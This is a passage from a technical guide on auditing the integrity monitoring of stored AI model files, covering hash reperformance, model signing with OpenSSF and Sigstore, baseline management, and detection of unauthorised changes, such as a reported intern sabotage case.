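Even then, a fault rate below 5% doesn't prove that the job checked every model, because a sample of 59 records can easily miss the failures that matter most. If a full disk stopped every check for one week, 228 results would be missing, or about 1.9% of the total, and the sample would include none of them 32% of the time. If the job skipped one model all year, 52 results would be missing, and the sample would miss them all 77% of the time.

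The records are already digital, so a short script can count the results for every model and every week, and there is little reason to sample them for gaps. Sampling is better for slower work, such as tracing a result back to the original log, confirming that someone approved an exception, or reviewing the incident tickets for failed checks.

### Recomputing the hashes

A complete set of passes may still come from a job that doesn't work. It might compare each file's recorded hash with itself, or reuse last week's value if the file's date hasn't changed. Auditors guard against this through reperformance, which means carrying out the control again independently and comparing the results. For a stored model, the steps are:

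1. The auditor chooses some models, mostly at random but including a few of the most important.
2. A program that the auditor supplies or has verified reads every file in each set from storage and computes its hash.
3. The auditor compares these hashes with the baseline and with the values that the company's job recorded at its latest check.

If all three values agree, the job recorded the right hash. If the job has just reported a pass but the auditor's hash differs from the baseline, either the file changed after the check or the job is faulty. Immediately rerunning the job helps to distinguish these cases, because a working job should now fail the file. Reperformance on intact files can't show that the job would raise an alarm over a changed one. To test that, the auditor arranges a harmless change, which is called a seeded test.

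The auditor must read the stored files instead of relying on hashes reported by the provider. In the experiments by Tadi and colleagues, the auditing program downloads and hashes each file, because a provider that had lost or altered a file could keep returning the original hash. They also consider a provider that returns correct data for only some requests. An auditor can reduce this risk by reading the files from the same location and with the same kind of account as the production servers.

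Tadi and colleagues also timed a full audit of 1,000 files. Fetching the data took 94% of the time and computing the hashes less than 4%. The files were small and everything ran on one machine, so the proportions will differ for large models, but an auditor planning reperformance should first find out how fast the storage can deliver the data. Fetching Kimi K3 over a network link of 10 gigabits a second would take at least 21 minutes.

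Reperformance shows the state of the files on only one day, so it can't replace the year's records. It supports them by confirming that the job computes correct hashes.

### Why random blocks are not enough

Reading every byte of every model takes time, so an organisation may propose to check a random part of each file. Cryptographers have studied this idea in detail. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, introduced a way for a customer to test whether a storage provider still has a file, without downloading it. It works as follows:

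1. The customer divides the file into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each.
2. The customer uploads the blocks and tags, keeps the key, and may delete the local copy.
3. Later, the customer sends a challenge that selects some blocks at random.
4. The provider combines the selected blocks and their tags into one short proof.
5. The customer verifies the proof with the key.

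The provider can mathematically combine many tags into one, so the proof stays small however many blocks the customer selects. The provider can't prepare the proof in advance because it doesn't know which blocks the customer will select.

*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a later journal version by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, shows that if a provider has corrupted 1% of a file of 10,000 blocks, a challenge covering 460 random blocks will reveal it with more than 99% probability. The calculation is almost the same as for the check records. The chance of missing all the corrupted blocks is about 0.99^460, or just under 1%. The number of blocks needed barely depends on the size of the file, so 460 would also be enough for a file a thousand times larger if 1% of it had changed.

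An attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour need not alter anything like 1% of it. Take a model of 810 GB, divided into blocks of 4 MiB (about 4.2 million bytes). It has about 193,120 blocks. The chance that a check of 460 blocks includes at least one altered block is:

| Altered blocks | Share of the model | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,931 | 1% | 99% |
| 193 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 2.4% |
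| 1 | 0.0005% | 0.24% |

If only one block has been altered, the chance of finding it is the number of blocks checked divided by the total, or 460/193,120. One block can hold more than eight million weights in the four-bit format that Kimi K3 uses, so an attacker could make many changes inside it. Checking a fresh sample every week would give only a 12% chance of finding that block within a year. To reach 99% in one check, the auditor would have to include 99% of the blocks, which is almost as much work as hashing the whole model.

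Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that random checks cannot detect the corruption of a very small part, such as one byte. They therefore add redundant data from which the owner can reconstruct damaged blocks. The owner can then repair small damage, and a random check is likely to detect damage too large to repair. This works well for an archive, where the owner's main fear is losing data. It helps much less with a model in use, because a server that loads an altered block without first checking it will run the altered model, even if the original is recoverable.

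The saving is also modest for an organisation with direct access to its own storage. A program that hashes one gigabyte a second can process the 810 GB in less than fourteen minutes. Random block checks are a sensible way to detect whether a provider has discarded part of a large archive, but they don't meet the aim of MDS-08.

A customer can also challenge the provider on every block, so the result no longer depends on chance. The provider then has to read the whole file, but the customer still receives only a short proof. If the provider supports this method, it would suit a customer who wants complete checks without downloading the file.

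### Access and frequency at AI developers

Much of this evidence is sensitive, and letting outsiders read a company's model weights creates a new opportunity for theft. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine this problem for developers of the most capable models in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They base their proposal on auditing standards and practice in other industries, and they give reasons for their recommendations but no results from trying them.

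They divide the information auditors use into four categories. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts, and procedural information covers how the company has designed its controls. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what people do in practice. Technical information includes logs, system settings and the weights themselves. They argue that without operational information, auditors can assess a control's design but not whether it works. If a company withholds technical information, the auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance and explain how this affects their conclusions.

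An auditor of integrity monitoring can obtain most of the technical evidence without taking any weights away. The three lists and the check records contain no weights. Reperforming a check requires a program that reads the weights, but it can run on a machine inside the company's network and report only the hashes. Gomez and colleagues recommend similar precautions, including isolated rooms for sensitive work, time-limited access, and monitoring of the auditor's session.

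The choice of auditor also affects access. Employees can work within the company's existing security, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An external firm looks more independent, but the company has to share sensitive data with it or restrict what it can examine. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. In an audit of stored models, company staff could run the hashing program while an outside specialist chose the models, verified the program and watched it run.

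The Cloud Security Alliance's control A&A-02 requires an independent assessment at least once a year. Gomez and colleagues report that yearly audits are also usual for high-risk areas in other industries. They warn that the findings may quickly go out of date at an AI developer, where teams and systems change fast. More frequent full audits would take a lot of engineers' time. For technical controls such as logging and access, they suggest supplementing periodic audits with continuous auditing, in which software gathers and assesses evidence automatically.

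The comparison of registry, storage and monitoring job suits this approach well. A script could run it every night and report any model missing from any of the three lists, which would reveal the twelve unmonitored versions within a day of upload. Somebody then has to check the script, a problem that Gomez and colleagues also raise about automated audit tools. At the annual audit, the auditor can repeat the comparison by hand and check whether the script missed anything.

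### What a cloud customer can rely on

A company that stores models with a large cloud provider usually can't inspect the provider's systems, so it has to rely on other auditors' reports, its contract, and its own checks.

The most common report is SOC 2, in which an independent accounting firm assesses a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. Only Type 2 gives evidence that monitoring operated. But the criteria are general and the provider describes the controls it uses to meet them, so a favourable report may contain nothing about the integrity of model files.

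The customer should therefore check whether the listed tests include one of integrity checks on the storage service it uses, and read any exceptions. It should also read the section on controls that the provider expects customers to operate. If verifying file hashes is among them, the provider's favourable result doesn't cover it. The report also covers only the audit period. For the months since then, the provider may issue a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has tested that statement.

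STAR is the Cloud Security Alliance's public register of cloud providers' security assessments. A level 1 entry contains the provider's own answers to a questionnaire, while level 2 involves an outside assessor. The customer also needs to know which set of controls the assessment used. The Alliance's guidelines for auditing cloud providers mark the steps that come from its older Cloud Controls Matrix, and none of the steps for MDS-08 are marked. A STAR entry based only on the older matrix is therefore weak evidence about model checksums, even at level 2.

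A contract can fill some of these gaps if the customer negotiates before signing. Large providers seldom let each customer send in its own auditor, but they may agree to supply results. Useful terms would give the customer the date, method and outcome of every check on its models, prompt notice of any failed or missed check, and an auditor's report that specifically covers this monitoring. The customer also needs the right to read back all its files at any time.

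With that right, a customer who uploads its own model can hash every file first, keep the list outside the provider's control, and later download the files and hash them again. Tadi and colleagues propose a tree of hashes that reduces the whole list to a single 32-byte value. To verify any one of 10,000 files, the customer downloads it and obtains 14 other hashes from the provider. The customer does not have to trust those hashes, because a false one would give the wrong final value. Tadi and colleagues publish the 32-byte value on a blockchain so that anyone can check the files. A single customer has less need of the tree, since a full list of 10,000 SHA-256 values takes up only 320 kB.

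Downloading a large model every week may be slow and expensive. The customer can instead rent a machine from the same provider, in the same data centre, and hash the files there. This avoids most of the transfer but relies on the provider's hardware to report the correct hash. For a moderately important model, a monthly check on the rented machine and a yearly download to the customer's own machine would be a reasonable compromise.

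Neither check covers copies the customer can't read. If the provider also runs the model, it may keep working copies on its own servers, and these could differ from the stored files the customer verified. If the provider's reports don't cover integrity monitoring and the contract doesn't entitle the customer to the monitoring results, the customer's auditor should record the requirement as "other than satisfied" for lack of evidence, even if the provider has an excellent reputation.

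## The baseline: what the files are compared with

An integrity check can be no more trustworthy than its baseline, the recorded hashes of the approved model files. *Modelstamp* (2026), a paper on a tool that checks model files before a program loads them, states that a successful check establishes only that a file is consistent with its recorded manifest. If somebody recorded the wrong hashes or later replaced the right ones, the weekly job will keep passing the wrong files, and an auditor who reads its log will find nothing wrong.

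### From approval to retirement

An organisation should compute the baseline from the files it actually tested. Suppose a team evaluates a model on Monday, copies it to production storage on Wednesday, and lets the monitoring job record the hashes on its first run on Friday. If someone alters a file on Tuesday, the job will record the altered file as the approved one. The team can avoid this by hashing the files before the evaluation and checking the hashes after the copy. The approval should include the hash, because a name like "support-model-v4" doesn't identify the exact file contents.

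CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, and no later than when it is added to a model hub (a public site or internal store for sharing models). Google (2025) recommends signing during training and verifying before every use. Google's approach assumes the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

The baseline should be stored where the people and programs that can change model files can't change it. Write-once storage or a separate cloud account with different administrators works better than a separate folder, which isn't enough if one administrator controls both folders. The monitoring job needs permission to read the baseline but not to change it. A small firm where one person administers everything can at least send a copy of each new baseline to someone outside the technical team, such as its accountant, so that an auditor has something to compare with.

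Every approved update to a model needs a new baseline. Engineers should not record it with a script that saves the new hashes whenever a check fails. That is the easiest method, but it would let an unauthorised change pass every check after the first failure. Someone with authority, other than the person who changed the files, should approve each replacement. The record needs the old and new hashes, the reason, the time, and the names of the requester and the approver.

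The organisation should record a replacement baseline as a new entry and keep the old one. It will need old baselines when it restores an earlier version, when a customer asks about a copy downloaded last year, or when an investigator wants to know what the servers were running in March. Keeping them takes almost no storage because hashes are short.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

An organisation can keep its baseline as a plain list in a protected place, or it can sign the list. The format that CoSAI recommends for signing is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signature is detached, meaning that it is in a separate file and leaves the model's own files unchanged. That file has three layers, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity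 and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) sets out:

1. At the centre is the manifest, with the path and hash of each file. It follows in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a general format for claims about software, which labels every hash with its algorithm.
2. An envelope holds the manifest together with the signature over it.
3. An outer bundle adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

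Signing one manifest ties the files of a release together, which signing each file separately does not. With separate signatures, an intruder could combine the weights from one release with the configuration from another, and every signature would still be valid.

Red Hat's *rh-model-signing*, a packaged version of the open-source signing tool, verifies a model in this order:

1. It checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and comes from the signer the user named.
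2. It hashes the model's files on disk and builds a second manifest from the results.
3. It compares the two manifests, and the model fails if they differ.

In an elliptic-curve signature scheme, the private key is a secret number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed public point on the curve. To sign data with hash *z*, the signer picks a fresh random number *k* and computes *r*, the horizontal coordinate of the point *kG*, and *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k*, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). The verifier computes (*z*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*, which equals *kG* if the signature is genuine, and checks that its horizontal coordinate is *r*. Changing any hash in the manifest changes *z*, so the check fails. Computing a new *s* to fit requires *d*, and nobody has a practical way to find *d* from *Q* on a conventional computer.

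Red Hat demonstrates a failed check by signing one of IBM's Granite models and then deleting its config.json. The tool reports a "signature mismatch", although the signature is still valid and the problem is the missing file. An engineer who took the message literally might start by checking the key. Sigstore's *Releases*, the release notes for the original tool, list more informative mismatch errors from version 1.1.0.

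The same version introduced an option to ignore files that are in the model's folder but not in the manifest. This is useful when another program writes a log or cache to the folder, but it also lets other added files go undetected, whereas the payment card rules count added files as modifications. The signer can also exclude certain paths, so changes to those files can go undetected too. The tool records these exclusions in the signature and can skip the same paths automatically at verification. The auditor should therefore read both the verification command and the recorded exclusions, and check whether the program that loads the model ever reads any of the excluded paths.

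### Who can sign

OMS works with several kinds of key. With a company certificate, an internal certificate authority certifies that a key belongs to, for example, the release team, and a verifier needs only the authority's certificate. A bare key is simpler, but it has no name or expiry date attached, and each verifier has to get the public key from a source they trust. In both cases somebody must guard a private key for years. Red Hat's package can use a key inside a hardware device that signs without releasing the key. An intruder who gains access to the device may still be able to sign with it, but can't copy the key.

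*Modelstamp* uses a different method, HMAC, in which the signer and the verifier share one secret. Anyone who can verify a manifest this way can also forge one, so an intruder who takes over the monitoring server can write a new baseline. Public-key signatures avoid this problem. In *Modelstamp*, a verifier that has a list of trusted keys rejects any unsigned manifest. This rule is worth copying because without it, the verifier could accept an unsigned manifest that an intruder had substituted for the signed one.

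Sigstore, an open-source signing project, removes the need for a long-lived key. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity for about ten minutes. The tool signs the manifest, discards the key and records the event in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. The log entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, so people can still verify the model long after the certificate expires. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a guard against a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. The log provides this protection only if somebody reads it, and Red Hat advises signers to watch it for unexpected uses of their identity.

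Public logs have proved useful for web certificates. After attackers compromised eight keys of the certificate authority eMudhra, Chrome's team searched the logs and found no rogue certificates, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026). A company whose bare signing key leaks has no such log to search unless it kept its own record of every signature.

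Sigstore moves the risk from the key to the login. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that someone who compromises the automated workflow that publishes a software package can publish a malicious release under the project's own identity. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a software flaw, fixed in November 2026, that let anyone with a single stolen login token keep signing indefinitely. An auditor should check that the organisation has installed such fixes wherever it verifies models.

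### Who signs models today

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, just before publication. These include a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows which files NVIDIA published, but not whether they match what Meta released. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download its public certificate from the catalogue's own server. An intruder who controlled that server could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful customer would save the certificate once and use that copy from then on.

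IBM signs Granite models with Sigstore, through its own login service, but calls the feature experimental and warns that changes to it may break existing uses. IBM's verification command names the IBM identity that must have signed the model and excludes two paths that belong to Git, the version-control program many people use to download models.

Model hubs have been slower to adopt signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype, built by Google and the hub Kaggle, that signs each model automatically on upload and restricts who may sign for an organisation. Hugging Face had no signing feature of its own in late 2025, according to ralphbean, a contributor to the signing project, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*. Authors can still upload a signature file beside their model, but a company that downloads an open-weight model may well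 find none. If so, it can compare its download with the hashes on the publisher's page, then compute and sign its own baseline. In ralphbean's proposal, a corporate security team adds its own signature after verifying the earlier ones.

Sigstore's developers class their signing tool as alpha software, and *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) was still its latest release in May 2026. Red Hat numbers its own version separately and released 1.0.1 as a preview in April 2026, so an auditor should note the package's name as well as its version number. The version matters because the command-line program in Sigstore's 1.0 had a serious bug. After a failed verification, it also reported that the verification had passed. Sigstore fixed this in 1.0.1.

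### When the hash and the model disagree

A hash identifies bytes, while the people who approve a model care about how it behaves. The two usually change together, but not always:

| Case | File hashes | Model | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, split into different files | Change | Same | A comparison of the weights themselves |
| Exact conversion to another format | Change | Same | The conversion record, or a repeat of the conversion |
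| Quantisation | Change | **Changes** | The conversion record and a new approval |
| Adapter added beside the weights | Listed files don't change | **Changes** if a server loads the adapter | A manifest that includes the adapter, and the server's settings |
| Old signed version put back | Match the old baseline | **Changes** | A register of which version should be in service |

Large models are split into many files, called shards, partly because hubs limit file sizes. Red Hat reports that Hugging Face recommends shards of about 20 GB. A company may split the same weights differently to suit its own storage. Suppose the owner of the toy model splits its weight file, abc, into ab and c. The SHA-256 values of the new files begin fb8e20fc and 2e7d2c03, and neither matches the baseline value, ba7816bf. Joining these two files would restore the original hash, but joining real weight files usually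 wouldn't, because each usually begins with a header that describes its contents.

An engineer must instead load both sets and compare every tensor, a named block of weights such as one layer's matrix. If the names, dimensions, number formats and values all agree, the weights are the same. A manifest with one hash per tensor would automate this comparison. Red Hat mentions this option, but its package can so far hash only whole files or sections of files, and splitting the model differently changes the boundaries of both. The organisation should record a baseline for the new files and attach the result of the comparison.

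Quantisation rounds each weight to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. If the permitted values are multiples of 0.125, every weight between 0.0625 and 0.1875 becomes 0.125. The original weights can't be recovered from the rounded file, so the auditor has to check it by repeating the conversion from the approved files, with the same tool and settings, and comparing the hashes. Some quantisation methods give different output on different machines. In those cases the auditor has to rely on the conversion record and on who had access to the machine that did the conversion.

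The signature on the original model doesn't cover the quantised one, a problem that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls a verifiability gap. CoSAI says producers must sign each derived model separately. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that the overhead of new hashes and signatures at every step adds up over a model's life. The overhead is worthwhile because, without a record linking the files in service to the approved ones, the company is monitoring an original that none of its customers use. The record should include the input hash, the tool and its version, the settings and the output hash. Since rounding can alter a model's answers, the quantised version also needs its own tests and approval.

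An adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing any of the listed files. A common type, LoRA, leaves a matrix of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices when the model runs, so the server uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* measures 4,096 by 4,096 and *B* has eight columns, the adapter needs 65,536 numbers for that matrix, or 0.4% as many as *W*. Strict verification will reject an adapter file added to the model's folder. Verification will pass if the operator has chosen to ignore unlisted files, or if the adapter is in a different folder. The organisation should approve the base model and the adapter as one set, with one manifest, and check the server's settings to see which adapters it loads.

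A restored old version is the hardest case to detect with signatures. Suppose version 2 of a model corrects a chat template that exposed private instructions to users, and an intruder restores version 1 and its signature file. Every file matches the manifest beside it and the signature is genuine, so the check fails only if it compares the files with the baseline for version 2. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add details including the model's version to OMS, but a signed version number helps only a verifier who knows which number to expect.

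*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes that the settings for each service can specify the expected hash as well as the permitted signer. If the settings contain the hash of version 2, a correct check will reject version 1. Restoring version 1 may still be legitimate, because engineers often return to an earlier version when a new one causes problems. In that case they can verify the old files against the retained baseline, and they need to record who decided to use them.

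### Do signatures replace the checksum store?

A signed manifest contains the same hashes as a checksum store, and an intruder can't forge it without the signing key. It can be stored beside the model and included with every copy. A second, separately protected list of hashes may therefore seem unnecessary, particularly to an organisation that already signs its models to comply with MDS-09.

The restored old version is one reason to keep a separate record. A stolen key is another, because a thief can use it to sign an altered model, but the model's hash will still differ from the recorded one. Signatures also can't reveal that a model is missing. If someone deletes a whole folder, the signature is deleted too, and a job that verifies only the signature files it finds will report no failures.

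The separate record can be very small. CoSAI describes a root hash, a single value that identifies the whole manifest. For each model version, the organisation needs to keep the root hash, the permitted signer, and whether the version should be in service. For the company with 240 registered versions, the root hashes total less than 8 kB. Signing lets the company store the full manifests anywhere, but the separate record must still be kept in a separate account or write-once storage.

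A company that only monitors its own storage could do without signatures, since a well-protected list of hashes detects the same changes. Signatures are most useful when models move between organisations, because the recipient can check the files without access to the sender's records. They also tie each manifest to a named signer, which makes approvals easier to trace.

### Auditing the baseline

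The auditor first traces a sample of baselines to their approvals and checks that the hash in each approval matches the one the monitoring job uses. The auditor then works in the other direction, from the store's change history to the approvals. If the history has 31 changes and the organisation can produce only 29 approvals, someone has to explain the other two changes. The auditor should also ask about any approval dated after the change, even if the explanation is an urgent weekend repair.

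Next, the auditor lists every account that can alter a baseline, including administrators, automated jobs, and anyone able to grant themselves access. The auditor then compares this list with the accounts that can write model files. Any account on both lists could alter a model and hide the change. The organisation could remove one of the two permissions from each of these accounts, or require a second person to approve every change to a baseline.

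The auditor asks where each private signing key is, who can use it, and what happens when one of those people leaves. A hardware device or key service usually keeps a log of each key's use. If the log shows 52 signatures in a year with 50 approved releases, the auditor should find out what the other two were for. With Sigstore, the auditor compares the releases with the public log, and lists the people who can log in as the signing identity or edit the workflow that signs. The auditor also checks that the verification settings name the expected signer, because otherwise a valid signature from anyone could pass.

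Finally, the auditor looks for an independent copy of the model and hashes it. For an open-weight model, this can be a fresh download from the publisher, after checking any signature. For a model the company trained itself, it might be a write-once backup or the copy that an outside laboratory evaluated. A second copy from the same storage doesn't count, since whoever altered one could have altered both. If the hashes match the baseline, the auditor has good evidence that the company recorded the right files. If they differ, either the copy or the baseline could be wrong, and the approval record should show which hash the company meant to accept. If no independent copy exists, the auditor can report that the files match the recorded baseline, but should add that nothing outside the company's own systems confirms that the baseline is correct.

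## Detecting an unauthorised change

A failed check against a sound baseline shows that a stored file differs from the approved one, but not why. An unauthorised change is only one of four possible causes.

### Four causes of a failed check

A file may fail its check because an engineer installed and recorded an approved update but the monitoring job still uses the old baseline. It may also fail because a manager approved an update in conversation and nobody wrote the approval down, because a failing disk or an interrupted copy damaged the file, or because somebody changed the file without approval.

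The hash fails to match in all four cases. To tell them apart, the organisation needs its change records, which show which changes were approved, and its access logs, which show which account wrote to the file and when.

| Cause | Change record | Access log | The changed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and recorded | Names the file and its new hash | A write at the agreed time | Matches the hash in the record |
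| Approved but unrecorded | None, or no hash in it | A write by an account that normally does this work | Usually a working update |
| Accidental corruption | None | No write, or one that broke off | Often cut short or full of zeros, but may differ by one bit |
| Unauthorised | None, or one for a different change | A write by any account, or a gap in the log | May look entirely normal |

In the toy model, the auditor can't tell from the contents of config.json whether a disk fault or an intruder changed it. The file changed from 0 to 1, and in the usual encoding those digits differ in a single bit, which either could have flipped. If the log shows that an account wrote to the file early on a Sunday morning, a disk fault is unlikely. If the log shows no write, corruption is more likely, but the auditor should first confirm that logging was on and that nobody could have deleted entries.

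Approved but unrecorded changes are hard to verify because the evidence is often someone's memory. A manager who says they approved the update may be right, or may be protecting a colleague. An email or chat message from before the change is good evidence of approval. Without one, the auditor can't confirm the approval and should report the missing record, even if the update was harmless.

In Amazon's cloud storage service, S3, upload checksums can help show whether a model file was corrupted or replaced. Nobody can edit a file in S3 in place, so every change is a new upload. S3 verifies each upload with a checksum and keeps the value with the file. *Checksum Verification*, a guide from the digital preservation service DuraCloud, uses this value to find out which of two copies has decayed, since the corrupt copy no longer matches its own upload checksum. The same test works for a model file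 that fails against its baseline. If the file also fails against its upload checksum, the bytes changed inside the storage, which points to corruption. If it matches its upload checksum, somebody uploaded a different file, and the access log should show which account did so.

### Valid access is not approval

It would be a mistake to close a case just because the log shows that the account that wrote to the file had permission to do so, as a dispute at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, shows.

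ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024. It later alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July to disrupt a team's model training because the intern was unhappy with how the team shared its computing resources. The company sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and said the interference had affected a research project but no official projects, according to TechNode (2024). 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) reports that a court found the intern in breach of contract and awarded 500,000 yuan. ByteDance's appeal was still under way in October 2026, according to the news site 凤凰网 (2026).

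The two sides disagree about how far the interference went. The intern admits to using a program to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, and denies anything worse. Five former colleagues allege sabotage from March to late July, including noise added to the weights of a text encoder, a model that converts written prompts into numbers. According to a second article from 虎嗅网 (2026), the colleagues' allegations are one side's account, and the intern had not yet publicly responded to them.

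The intern told a podcast quoted by 杨 (2026) that the company withdrew the intern's working access to the team's systems only after it discovered the interference. A log could therefore have shown only a permitted account at work. Write permission covers a type of work and usually lasts for months, so it doesn't show that anyone approved a particular change. The auditor should match each write to a change record for that file, with a date and a hash, and treat a write without one as unexplained even if the account belongs to a trusted colleague.

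The case also shows a limit of integrity monitoring. A hash comparison would not reveal that a running job had been stopped, because stopping it changes no stored model file. A stored encoder with noise added to it would fail the next check, provided the encoder was in the baseline.

IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (August 2026) reported Beijing's first criminal conviction for damaging an AI model. The court sentenced an algorithm engineer to five years and ten months in prison and ordered compensation of about 204,000 yuan to the engineer's own company.

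### Scheduled checks and write alerts

An organisation can detect changes in several ways, and each has different gaps:

| Design | When it detects a change | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled re-hashing | At the next check | Changes that somebody reverses before the check |
| Alerts on write events | Within seconds or minutes | Corruption, and writes that bypass the file system |
| Verification at load | When a server next loads the model | Files that nobody loads |
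| Kernel-verified storage | When a program reads the altered part | Parts that nobody reads |
| Checksums computed by the storage service | When the customer compares the values | False values from the provider |

Scheduled re-hashing detects any change to a file's bytes, whatever the cause, as long as the change is still there when the job reads the file. An intruder with full control of the machine running the job could give the job the original bytes and the model server the altered ones. A more ordinary problem is that operating systems keep recently read files in memory, so a job that runs just after a server has loaded the model may hash the copy in memory and miss damage on the disk. Running the job from a separate machine with read-only access reduces both risks.

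Alerts on write events come from the operating system or storage service, which reports each time somebody writes, renames or deletes a file in the model's folder. They reveal a change even if somebody reverses it ten minutes later. A detailed event also records which account made the change, which the organisation needs to establish the cause.

Monitoring tools have different gaps. On Linux, the inotify mechanism is easy to set up, but its events don't identify the user. It also doesn't cover subfolders unless a program adds each one, and it can lose events when too many arrive at once. The Linux audit system does record the user and the program, if someone has written rules for the folders that hold the models. S3 doesn't log reads and writes to individual files by default, so the auditor should check that the organisation has turned this logging on wherever it stores models.

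Write alerts are fast, but they miss changes that produce no write event. This happens when a disk decays or when someone alters the data beneath the file system, for instance by writing directly to the disk. Scheduled checks are slower but more thorough. A good arrangement is to hash a file immediately after every write event and re-hash everything once a week.

### Verification at load

*Modelstamp* describes the order in which a program should verify a model when loading it. The program first authenticates the manifest if it is signed, then confirms that the model file exists, compares its size and SHA-256 value with the recorded ones, and compares the installed software with the versions on record. It rebuilds the model in memory only after these checks, because some file formats, including Python's pickle, can run hidden code during rebuilding. A wrong size or hash stops the load. By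 default, a different software version only produces a warning, because it doesn't mean that anyone has changed the model.

The paper tests eight manipulations. Verification rejected four of them:

- an altered model
- an edited hash in the manifest
- an unsigned manifest in place of a signed one
- a manifest signed with an unknown key

It accepted the other four, as the design predicts:

- a model replaced together with its unsigned manifest
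- edited descriptive details in an unsigned manifest
- a replacement signed by someone who holds the shared secret key
- an older model restored with its own valid manifest

An auditor could try the same eight on a test copy of the organisation's own system. For each one that goes undetected, the organisation should be able to name another control that would catch it.

If a program hashes the file on disk and then opens it again to load it, someone could also swap the file in between. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a paper from Intel Labs, discusses this risk for models that the main processor checks and a graphics processor (GPU) then runs. Gan and Ghodsi avoid the gap by hashing the weights once they are in the GPU's memory, so the check covers the copy the server will use. However, their model hash covers only the weights, so the altered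 config.json would need a separate check. If the weights came in a pickle file, any hidden code would already have run by the time of the check.

### Read-only and kernel-verified storage

Making a folder read-only prevents careless changes, but an administrator can usually turn the setting off. Linux has two stronger features, fs-verity and dm-verity, which verify data as programs read it.

When an administrator enables fs-verity on a finished file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) divides the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and builds a tree of hashes over them. After that, nobody can write to the file. Whenever the kernel fetches a block from the disk, it hashes it and checks the result against the tree. If the two don't match, the read fails, and the program loading the model gets an error instead of altered weights. The tree adds less than 1% to the storage, or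 about 6.4 GB for an 810 GB model.

fs-verity protects a file's contents but not its name. An intruder who can write to the folder could delete the protected file and put another in its place. The loading program must therefore get the file's fs-verity value from the kernel and compare it with the baseline. This takes almost no time, even for a large file, because the kernel has already built the hash tree. The value differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256, so the organisation has to record both.

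The dm-verity hash tree covers a whole disk volume, including the names of files and folders, so adding, removing or replacing a file changes the hash at the top. Every update requires a new volume, so dm-verity works better for released models than for a folder of experiments. The auditor should ask where the server gets the top hash, because an intruder who can change the hash there could substitute another volume. The auditor should also check what happens after a mismatch, since one option only logs the error and lets the read continue.

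Neither feature checks data that nobody reads, such as an idle backup. Both record errors in the system log of the affected machine, where they may go unnoticed unless the organisation forwards them to its monitoring system.

### Checksums computed by Amazon S3

An organisation that keeps its models in cloud storage may have to download them to hash them. AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces a new way to verify the content* (2025) announced an alternative in August 2025, a job in which S3 itself computes the checksums. (AWS is Amazon's cloud division.) It works in five steps:

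1. The customer provides a list of files. AWS calls this list a manifest, but it contains no hashes.
2. The customer chooses an algorithm and one of two types of checksum, full-object or composite.
3. S3 reads each stored file and computes the value.
4. S3 writes a report with each file's name, version, success or error code, and computed value.
5. The customer compares the values with its own records.

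The last step, comparing the report with baseline checksums, is easy to overlook. AWS's *Checking object integrity for data at rest in Amazon S3* tells customers to use the checksums in their own databases, because S3 doesn't have the baseline. A success code in the report means only that S3 computed the file's checksum, so an altered file gets one too. An auditor who receives a report showing only successes should ask for the comparison as well.

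AWS's *Checking object integrity in Amazon S3* gives CRC-64/NVME as the default checksum algorithm, and the walkthrough in AWS's *Efficiently verify Amazon S3 data at scale with compute checksum operation* uses it for speed. An organisation that follows MDS-08 should choose SHA-256 instead, because a CRC doesn't resist tampering.

A full-object checksum is the hash of the whole file. For a composite checksum, S3 hashes each part of the file and then hashes the resulting values together. With two parts, the composite value is *H*(*H*(part 1) ‖ *H*(part 2)), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Splitting the same file at a different point gives a different composite value. AWS's *Checking object integrity for data uploads in Amazon S3* warns that copying a file may change this value, even though the data stay the same.

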